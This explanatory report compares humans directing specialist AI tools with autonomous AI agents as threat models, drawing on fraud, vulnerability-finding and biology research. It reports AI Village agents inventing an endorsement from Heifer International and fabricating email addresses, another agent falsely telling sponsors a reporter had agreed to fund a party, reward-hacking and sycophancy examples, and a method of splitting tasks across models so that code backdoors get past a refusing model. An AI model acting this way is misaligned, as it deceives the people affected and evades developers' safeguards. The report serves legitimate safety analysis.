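# People Directing Specialist AI Tools and AI Systems Acting on Their Own: Two Threat Models Compared

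## What are the two threat models, and how do they differ?

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what abilities and aims, by what route and within what limits. In the threat model of human-directed assembly, a person sets a goal, splits the work into parts, gives the parts to artificial intelligence (AI) tools, checks the results and combines them. In autonomous agency, an AI system makes its own plan, acts on it and adjusts to the results without a person steering it. Both can lead to the same harm, but a person does the planning in the first and the AI system does it in the second, so defenders have to look for different things.

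Threat models come from computer security, where the source of harm is usually an outside attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems use dangerous tools under pressure, applies the threat-model format to AI. It specifies an actor, the actor's goal and capabilities, and the assets that need protection. The actor is the AI system itself, which is competent with its tools and not inherently malicious. The risk arises when time or resources run short and a forbidden action is the quick way to finish the job. In human-directed assembly, the actor is instead a person with a motive, and the capabilities are what that person can do alone plus what the tools add.

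### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, such as a prediction or a piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most current models learn to do this from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A specialist model, such as a translation program or a voice cloner, is good at one kind of task and does not plan a whole operation. The general-purpose models behind chatbots can do many kinds of task, but a person can still use one like a specialist, for instance by asking it only to tidy up sentences.

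An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent can make plans and work through many uncertain steps with little to no human oversight. A coding agent that stops for its user's approval before every change meets only the first definition, because the user still controls what it does.

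The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of work. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines it as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. It includes the standing instructions at the start of every request and the code that passes the model's tool requests to a file system or a search function. A model in a bare scaffold answers a question and stops, while the same model in a richer one can send an email, read the reply and try again. This is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to document the whole set-up they tested, since the results may depend heavily on it.

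An open-weight model is one that anyone can download as a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall their copies. Open-weight models matter to both threat models because a criminal can retrain one until it stops refusing requests, and an agent built on one can run where the original developer cannot monitor it.

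### Four jobs in any operation

Every operation, honest or criminal, involves four jobs: setting the goal, splitting the task into parts that can be done separately (decomposition), carrying out the steps, and correcting errors. Error correction means noticing that a step has failed, then repairing it or changing the plan. It is easy to forget because it does not appear in a written plan, but a long operation rarely succeeds without it, since accounts get closed and messages bounce along the way.

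In human-directed assembly, the AI only carries out steps, while in autonomous agency it also breaks the task into steps, corrects errors, and may pursue aims that nobody gave it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed products sold as "AI agents" and found that definitions varied widely, but that the recent products shared some ability to take a goal, break it into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. This autonomy comes in degrees, so cases near the line between the two threat models are hard to classify.

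### One fraud, two routes

An example of human-directed assembly is a fraudster who uses AI models to collect donations for earthquake victims and keeps the money. The fraudster works out that the scheme needs an appeal in the donors' languages, pictures of the damage, and a convincing voice for phone calls, then uses a translation model, an image model, and a voice model to produce them. No model receives the others' work or has a record of what the pieces are for. When a donor points out that the ruined street in a picture could not be in that country, the fraudster orders a new picture.

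Every part of this scheme is real. The FBI (2024) warns that criminals use AI-generated text to appear believable in financial fraud, and that the tools can correct human errors that would otherwise be warning signs. It also lists synthetic images of natural disasters, which criminals use to draw donations to fraudulent charities, and cloned voices, which they use to plead for money. In January 2025, after the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans and during the Los Angeles wildfires, the FBI warned of scammers posing as disaster relief agencies and added that AI may make such fraud look more legitimate. The scheme is old and does not need AI, but the tools improve its parts.

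Suppose the owner of an honest charity gives an agent an email account, a website and a payment page, and tells it to raise as much money as it can for the earthquake victims. The agent plans a campaign, writes appeals and tracks the donations. Its truthful appeals bring in little, so it revises them, and the next batch claims an endorsement that a well-known relief organisation never gave. Donations go up, and later appeals describe a clinic that does not exist. Donors have given money because of false claims, as they did in the fraudster's scheme, but this time no person wanted that to happen.

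The second story is hypothetical, but something close to its middle part has happened. AI Village is a long-running project in which agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes what happened when the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the four Claude agents set out to promote it to charities. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined. Over tens of emails, the agents began to present this refusal as "social proof", and eventually claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Including a later campaign for a puzzle game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained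 falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached a human reader, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky searched the agents' written reasoning and found no stated intention to lie.

A case outside any research project follows the same pattern. Arthur (2026) quotes the Guardian reporter Aisha Down on an AI agent that was organising a party in Manchester and falsely told dozens of potential sponsors that she had agreed to cover the event.

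None of this shows that an agent told to raise money will usually commit fraud. In 2026, AI Village gave its agents a charity fundraiser and kept humans out of the group chat. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents built websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510. It reports no fraud. Humans kept some control, since the organisers added an approval step for unsolicited outreach (AI Digest, *#rest Collaboration Showcase*). In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market in which agents run coffee businesses, agents told only to maximise net income showed no misconduct. The researchers then added conditions that produce accounting fraud in human firms, by setting a sales or profit target higher than any model had reached and telling the agents that they would be replaced if they missed it. *MemeEconomy* (2026) applies similar pressure in a simulated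 market for internet memes, where agents must hit a financial target to stay in and are not instructed to choose harm. The charity story therefore requires the agent to have a reason to abandon honest methods as well as the freedom to plan, and a hard target could be that reason.

### The case in between

The fraudster could instead hand the whole scheme to an AI agent, telling it to set up a fake relief charity, collect as much money as possible and report back at the end of the month. In a delegated operation like this, a person supplies the goal, and an AI system plans, acts and makes corrections.

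| Job | Human-directed assembly | Delegated operation | Autonomous agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Fraudster: cheat donors | Fraudster: cheat donors | Charity owner: raise money. The agent adds the deception |
| Decomposition | Fraudster | Agent | Agent |
| Carrying out the steps | Translation, image and voice models | Agent | Agent |
| Error correction | Fraudster | Agent | Agent |

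The delegated operation and the autonomous case differ only in the top row. An investigator who had only the agent's emails and payment records might be unable to tell them apart, and would need to see the original instruction. The person who gave that instruction is a criminal in the delegated operation and a careless employer in the autonomous case.

### Who wants the harm, and who does the planning

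People often treat these two questions as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, describes misuse as humans using AI "as a tool" and misalignment as AI systems behaving unexpectedly. The delegated operation fits neither description well, because a human wants the harm, but an agent that runs a month-long scheme unattended is not much like a tool.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, offers definitions that are more useful here because they leave planning out. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper has separate categories for mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations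 or systems when no single one is at fault. It sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person differs a good deal from defending against a hostile AI system.

Shah and colleagues read "knowingly" broadly in their definition of misalignment. A harmful output counts as misaligned if its cause lies in the system or its training and is one the designers would not endorse, even if the system is not consciously lying. Their example is an AI system that trades on the stock market. Its training rewards it for making money and penalizes it when it is caught insider trading, which in effect rewards undetected fraud. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, and it would still be misaligned. The harm is a mistake if its cause lies outside the system, in facts it never received, as in their example of an AI system that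 tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral.

By this test, the poverty emails look closer to misalignment than to a mistake, at least for Claude Opus 4.1. Its memory file contained both the claim of "social proof" and a note that Heifer had declined, so it had the information that should have stopped it. If the agent had only repeated a wrong figure from a news site, that would have been a mistake.

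The two questions, who wants the harm and who plans it, give four combinations. If a person both wants and plans the harm, it is human-directed assembly. If a person wants it and an AI system plans it, it is a delegated operation, which is misuse however independently the agent acts. The charity agent that invents endorsements combines misalignment with AI planning. Misalignment can also occur when a person does all the planning. Shah and colleagues count sycophancy as misalignment, and cite an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. A charity manager who plans every step of a campaign and asks a model only whether the appeal is honest may get a sycophantic yes.

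*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reflects this separation in its notation, using separate variables for autonomy, misalignment and human misuse. It also points out that in misuse, a system may accurately follow a harmful human purpose. For example, the fraudster's agent can follow its instructions perfectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses misalignment to mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on context. The fraudster's agent is aligned only with its user. DeepMind classifies cases by the developer's intent, which makes this one misuse. That test works less well when the fraudster has retrained an open-weight model, since the fraudster is then partly its developer. The two categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights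 out of the company.

### Why the difference matters

A safeguard against one threat can be useless against the other. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, partly by limiting access to vetted users. This does not address misalignment, since the honest charity owner would pass any vetting. For misalignment, they propose better oversight in training and, as a backup, treating the model like an untrusted employee. Those measures do little about a fraudster who asks for a translation of an ordinary-looking appeal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly even increase the risk of misuse, because people can use the same techniques to fit a system to their own harmful aims.

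The two threat models also need different evidence, since a clean background check on an engineer gives no information about the model the engineer uses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which advises AI companies on the risks of models that their own staff use, asks for separate evidence about AI systems that misbehave on their own and about malicious insiders. Evidence of a model's motives comes from staged opportunities for misbehaviour and logs of past incidents, while evidence of staff motives comes from security vetting and records of violations.

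Tests of a model in conversation can also miss what it does as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to how it behaves inside a scaffold, where its inputs, outputs and interactions all differ, though the paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. In the AI Village's puzzle game campaign, Tekofsky found that most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first but started to drift from the facts after five to ten, so a test that stopped at the first email would have missed the problem.

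## Can specialist models supply the skills if a person does the planning?

The fraudster behind the fake earthquake appeal needed no special knowledge to split the scheme into a text, some pictures and a voice. A technically harder operation, such as breaking into well-defended software, also consists of steps. The strongest claim for human-directed assembly is that small or narrow models can do each step if a person does the planning. If that is true, keeping the most capable models away from criminals achieves less than it seems to, because a good planner could get the same result from weaker ones. Whether the claim is true depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the steps themselves and how much in choosing, checking and joining them.

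### Combining a model that refuses with one that cannot

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) first stated this claim formally. Its threat model has a set of models *M*, an adversary, and a rule *r* that scores an output 1 if it does what the adversary wants and 0 otherwise. At each turn the adversary looks at the transcript *τ* of earlier prompts and answers, picks a model *m* and writes a prompt *x*, so the adversary is a function, *a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*, *m*). The adversary wins as soon as an output scores 1, and loses if none does within a fixed number of turns. If *M* contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse that developers test for before a release.

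A person who could produce the harmful output unaided would have no use for the models, so a study of this kind of misuse has to assume that the adversary is limited in some way. Jones and colleagues mostly study an adversary who must fix a strategy in advance and let it run. Their results therefore probably underestimate what a person directing the models could do, because a person can look at each output and change course.

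"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" tests two ways of splitting a task. In manual decomposition, a person separates a hard but harmless part from an easy but harmful part, then gives the first to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the second to a weaker model that does not. In automated decomposition, the weak model generates harmless tasks related to the goal, the capable model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task. A person still sets up this sequence but no longer has to work out how to split each task.

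One experiment tested whether models could write working programs that contain a deliberate security flaw, the kind of code an attacker might try to slip into an open-source project. It used 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to write flawed code, and Meta's Llama 2 70B usually complied but could seldom write a working program. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then inserted the flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with zero for Opus alone and about 2% for Llama alone. Llama still managed only 3% when it did both steps itself, so the gain came from using a second model rather than from splitting the task. Inserting the flaw also required some skill, since the success rate fell to 4% when the smaller Llama 2 13B replaced the 70B model.

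Claude 3 Opus generated the exercises, and GPT-4 judged the results because paying security experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. A jump from 3% to 43% would probably remain even if GPT-4 misjudged many of them. The experiment doesn't show whether weak models can supply the skill. Opus was able to write the flawed program but refused, so splitting the task got around the refusal, while a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, still did the hard part. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both weak and frontier models improved. By 2026, cheap models were good enough for researchers to try working without a frontier model.

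### AISLE's test

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found security flaws up to 27 years old and had built working attacks on its own. One flaw that Anthropic highlighted had been in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for 17 years. The code copied incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit.

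In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether much cheaper models could find the same flaws. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, and argues in the article that the value lies in such systems and not in any one model. Fort cut out the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added some notes on what the surrounding program does, and gave it to eight small or cheap models, each in a single request and without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 US cents per million tokens, the word fragments providers charge for.

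A second showcase flaw, in the networking code of the operating system OpenBSD, depends on what happens when a counter runs past its maximum and starts again. Although Fort's prompt included a hint about this, only one of the eight models identified the whole flaw, and one that had done well on FreeBSD classified the code as robust.

Two days after the announcement, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. One recognised it as safe every time, and three never did. Those three would report a flaw in this function whether or not it had been repaired, so their reports are not evidence of one. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weaker than it sounds, and Fort accepts that other software has to catch such errors before a person can use the findings.

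### Which job did the isolation do?

Fort had already done the decomposition by isolating the function. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and the models received part of one. AISLE knew which part to send because Anthropic had published where the flaw was. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have that information. Fort acknowledges this in the article's caveats, but argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

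Others repeated the test but gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, three of them frontier models, first the whole file and then the single function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gave the model under test the file. The model divided it into chunks itself, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. Both companies sell security software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), a University College London study, gave three models the right file and tools for searching it.

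| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The function, with context or hints (Fort) | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| The function (Semgrep) | All three frontier models, 8 of 8 runs each | All elements in at most 4 of 40 runs |
| The file, which the model first divided (Vidoc Security) | Both models, 3 of 3 runs each | Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
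| The file, with search tools (David and Gervais) | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| The file (Semgrep) | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs |

The groups scored their runs differently, so only large gaps in the table mean much, such as the one between the first rows and the last. Even frontier models mostly missed the FreeBSD flaw in a file of about 1,700 lines, but they recognised it at once when given a single function. Narrowing down the code was therefore a large part of the work. Vidoc Security's result suggests that doing this within a file doesn't require an expert, since its models narrowed down the code themselves and then found the flaw every time. However, they were frontier models, and Vidoc had chosen the file.

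David and Gervais tested four other flaws, and their three models succeeded in 5, 1 and 0 of 18 attempts. The models usually failed because they settled early on another suspicious passage in the same file. The success rates understate what was possible at the time, because the model that David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of Claude Opus 4, which was a year old. The best result came from GPT-5.5, then a frontier model.

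A planner who does not know where to look can have cheap models search the whole program. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that puts every file through the same stages: a model writes a briefing on the file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the file with the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found the flaw in at least two of three runs, and all but one never raised a false alarm on the repaired version. The repeated review removed most of the false alarms from the first test. Fort reports no such success with the OpenBSD flaw, and says that the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

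AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from stronger coding assistants. A few were real and previously unknown, including a memory error about 26 years old, and the FreeBSD maintainers have confirmed some of them. All the experiments cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time of the people who could tell a real flaw from a plausible one.

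An outside test shows how much depends on that last stage. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. One model marked 30 findings as valid, but when the trainer checked them against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. The other model had noticed that flaw but dropped it as uncertain. On repeat runs, the first model caught the flaw 17 times out of 17 and the second kept it in 11 of 14, so both misses were partly bad luck. The trainer then added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the 30 findings to 5. The same model did the filtering, but it was applying a test devised by a person who understood the problem.

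Scanning everything thus moves the need for expertise from the start of the search to the end, where someone has to design the filters and judge what passes through them. Of the four jobs, the planner has less decomposition to do and more error correction.

A model can also do some of the directing. Niels Provos, a security researcher who committed the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, describes one such workflow on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. In it, one model reads a running journal and decides which specialised agent works next. Provos steered the first runs by hand and improved the instructions. Later, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 used the workflow without steering to find an 18-year-old flaw in a widely deployed library. A smaller model could not run the workflow at all, so a model that can carry out a single step may not be able to direct the whole process.

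AISLE has since measured the steps on a larger scale. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten cheap models the files that contained 95 publicly disclosed flaws. The best model rediscovered 65 in four attempts. Four different models with one attempt each found about 68, because they missed different flaws, and twelve attempts spread over three inexpensive models found 70 at about half the cost of the best model's four. This supports human-directed assembly, since several middling tools together found slightly more flaws than the best one alone. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which is used for web applications, but only 31% of those in C, which is used for much basic infrastructure. AISLE's own system had already found every flaw on the list, so the benchmark cannot show how cheap models do on flaws that such systems miss.

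In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses it. It counts AISLE's result among the signs that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million in usage credits into the search, so the money may explain part of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But at building exploits, it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISLE therefore has a good case on finding flaws but offers little evidence about exploiting them, which an attacker must also do.

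### Small models trained for one field

The models in AISLE's tests were mostly cheap, general-purpose models. A specialist model can do better in its own field, especially where software can check the answers. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes models, built at Cisco, that do the job AISLE had done by hand. Given a general description of a type of weakness and a program's complete code, the models search the code with simple read-only commands and name the files that contain the flaw. They were trained first on examples of security reasoning and code searches, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well the files they named matched the correct ones.

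The same Cisco team built the test. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) scores models by *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the named files that are right and *R* is the share of the right files that the model named. A perfect score is 1. Antares-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.223, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 0.229. Cisco started from a general model of the same size as Antares-3B, which scored 0.000. A full run of 500 tasks cost less than a dollar with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5.

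In an earlier case from chemistry, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained a general model with 24 billion parameters on 640,730 problems, such as altering a molecule so that it dissolves better. They first trained seven specialists, each on its own group of tasks, and then merged what these had learned into a single model called ether0. It beat human experts and the frontier models of mid-2025 at designing molecules. For some tasks, a model that predicts a property checked the answers, so an answer counted as correct if it satisfied that model, without a new experiment to confirm it.

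Other kinds of work show similar results. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate scientific software, raising its success rate from 6.5% to 46.6%, compared with 42.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. A larger version reached 64.1%, above the 59.8% reported for people. *GIANTS* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to anticipate the insights of later research from earlier papers, and two AI judges preferred it to much larger commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026), several specialist models work in sequence to produce inputs that trigger a flaw, and results were much worse when general models replaced them. That system keeps one general model, GLM-5.2, to pick out the relevant code.

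These comparisons somewhat favor the specialists, because developers had trained them, but not the general models, on the kind of task in the test. The advantage is still real for a person who needs exactly that task done. Training a specialist can take a lot of computing power. The last stage of ether0's training used 384 high-end processors for four days. But anyone can use the finished model if its developers publish the weights, as Cisco did with Antares.

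A cheap model can outperform a frontier model on a narrow enough task. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better than Mythos at finding one class of flaw, in which a website shows users records that belong to others. However, Mythos had been set up to look for many classes of flaw at once and was scored by a different method.

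### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialist models in a strict sense. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, or the effect of a mutation. Others generate new sequences that should fold into a chosen shape or bind to a chosen target. Medical researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but the worry is that somebody could use the same abilities to make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful.

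A person has to decide what to design, put the problem in a form that such a tool accepts, and pick out the promising candidates from the file it produces. Someone then has to make the molecule or organism and test it, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and many designs fail at that point. As in AISLE's first test, one expert works before the model runs and another afterwards, but here the checking happens in a laboratory and a failed attempt can take weeks.

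The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that rated about a quarter of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. More than half of those were fully open source. These ratings apply to the tools and don't measure how many people could do the rest of the work.

General-purpose models might supply some of the missing expertise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the top models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. A planner could therefore use a design tool alongside a free model that gives advice on laboratory problems. However, knowing the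 answer to a troubleshooting question is not the same as being able to carry out the experiment, and trials with human participants would be needed to measure how much such advice helps in practice.

### The parts that resist splitting

Finding where to look remains difficult for every kind of model. Antares nearly matched GPT-5.5, but both scores were low, and in 38% of the tasks none of the 27 models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested named a single correct file. The models could run only 15 commands to search each program, and would probably do better with more. Antares's narrow training also taught it to find flaws but did little to teach it to recognize when there was none. On programs whose developers had already fixed the flaw, Antares-3B correctly named no file in only 3% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5.

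Inventing a new route is harder to delegate, because the planner cannot ask for a step that nobody has thought of. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD needed more room than the flaw offered. Fort described this obstacle to the cheap models and asked how they would get around it. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested other routes that Fort found plausible, but nobody tested them, and recognizing the obstacle, which Fort had already done for the models, may have been the hardest insight. Fort places the likely limit of the cheap models between reasoning about an attack and devising a new way to deliver it.

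Planning research may be a similar skill. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to write research plans. The models' plans improved, even in fields they weren't trained on, but GPT-5-Thinking, a general model, still wrote much better plans.

The last part is joining the pieces. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models would find an interesting flaw, explain well why it mattered, and stop, whereas Mythos Preview could link several minor flaws into one serious attack. Each link has to provide what the next one needs, so a flaw that looks worthless alone may be essential, and a model given only its own part of the work has too little information to identify it. Failures also compound, so if each of five steps works 70% of the time and nobody notices or repairs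 the failures, the whole chain works only 17% of the time.

Weaker models lag behind the strongest ones at building exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, scored 21.4. A planner who relies on weaker models has to make up the difference with personal skill or wait for better models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks in general, two Chinese models performed similarly to American models released four to seven months earlier.

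## How much do a person's planning and corrections add?

A person who directs AI tools can notice and repair failed steps, which makes up for much of the tools' unreliability. In a simple model, an operation has *n* steps, an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a person repairs a failed step with probability *c*. A step succeeds if the AI gets it right or the person repairs it, so the whole operation succeeds with probability (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)ⁿ. In the table, the person repairs 80% of failures (*c* = 0.8).

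| Steps | Model's success rate per step | Whole operation, model alone | Whole operation, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 67% |

In a 20-step operation, the person adds 55 percentage points to the weaker model's chance of success but only 14 to the stronger one's. The person therefore adds less as models improve, if the operation stays the same length. In a 200-step operation, the person adds about as much to the stronger model's chance as to the weaker one's in 20 steps. In every row the person cuts the failure rate per step to a fifth, so the same model can complete about five times as many steps before its chance of success falls to one half. A fraudster who runs the same charity scam every year will have less to correct as models improve, but may not if the schemes keep getting longer.

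Planning affects the other two numbers. A good plan can reduce the number of steps or make each one easier, as Fort did in the AISLE test by extracting the function that contained the flaw.

### Do steps fail independently?

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found some support for this in data from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and estimated how long each would take a person. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under a constant failure rate, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The half-life of Anthropic's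 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes. This predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, whereas METR estimated 15 minutes.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

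Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. Its shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate declines. Hamilton's estimate was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. This would mean that both become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task without failing, and that the decline is steeper for people. Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of this result.

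The withdrawal may have been premature. Suppose an agent gets through each ten minutes of work 90% of the time on the half of tasks that suit it and 50% of the time on the rest. It then completes 70% of ten-minute tasks overall. Extrapolating from that at a constant failure rate gives 24% for 40-minute tasks, but the agent would actually complete 36%, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the ones that suit it. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot distinguish this kind of mixture from a real decline.

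Zhao instead uses repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task of double the length. If the rate declines, succeeding twice is harder, since the agent has to get through the risky early part both times. METR's repeated runs gave no evidence of a decline for any model. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, they suggested a rising failure rate. This result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the rise might only mean that tasks become difficult for an agent faster than they become long for a person. A constant rate therefore remains a reasonable first guess.

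*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how well models carry out a plan they are given. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem.

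For such models the steps are not independent. Correcting one error also prevents later ones, so the formula underestimates how much a person's corrections add. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate after earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Adding numbers is also much simpler than running an operation, where a mistake in the first step can make all later work useless even if an agent carries it out perfectly.

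### Comparisons with and without a person

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the first of three relevant security benchmarks, tested planning without correction. It used 40 tasks from competitions in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string. Eight models tried each task unaided, then with a series of questions that led towards the solution, such as which file contained the login details. The researchers had written the questions in advance, and nobody corrected an agent when it went wrong.

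The questions made little difference. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same, and no score changed by more than three tasks. When the two best models had three attempts at each task, the questions never lowered a score, and in one set-up they raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 20% to 27.5%. With the questions, it solved a task that had taken the fastest human team two hours, whereas no unaided model solved one that had taken longer than 11 minutes. Part of the gain may come from extra actions, since agents could take 15 on an unaided task and five on each question. On the hardest task, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out. A plan fixed in advance seems to help a little, but *Cybench* does not measure what a person adds by watching and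 responding.

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a person's help adds on 33 tasks in penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to check its defences. An agent running GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks on its own. In the assisted version, a person gave the agent one part of the task at a time, read its report, and chose the next part in response. The person could also point out mistakes for the agent to correct. With this help, the agent solved 64%. The gain was largest on 11 tasks built around real, publicly known flaws, where the agent solved one alone and eight with help.

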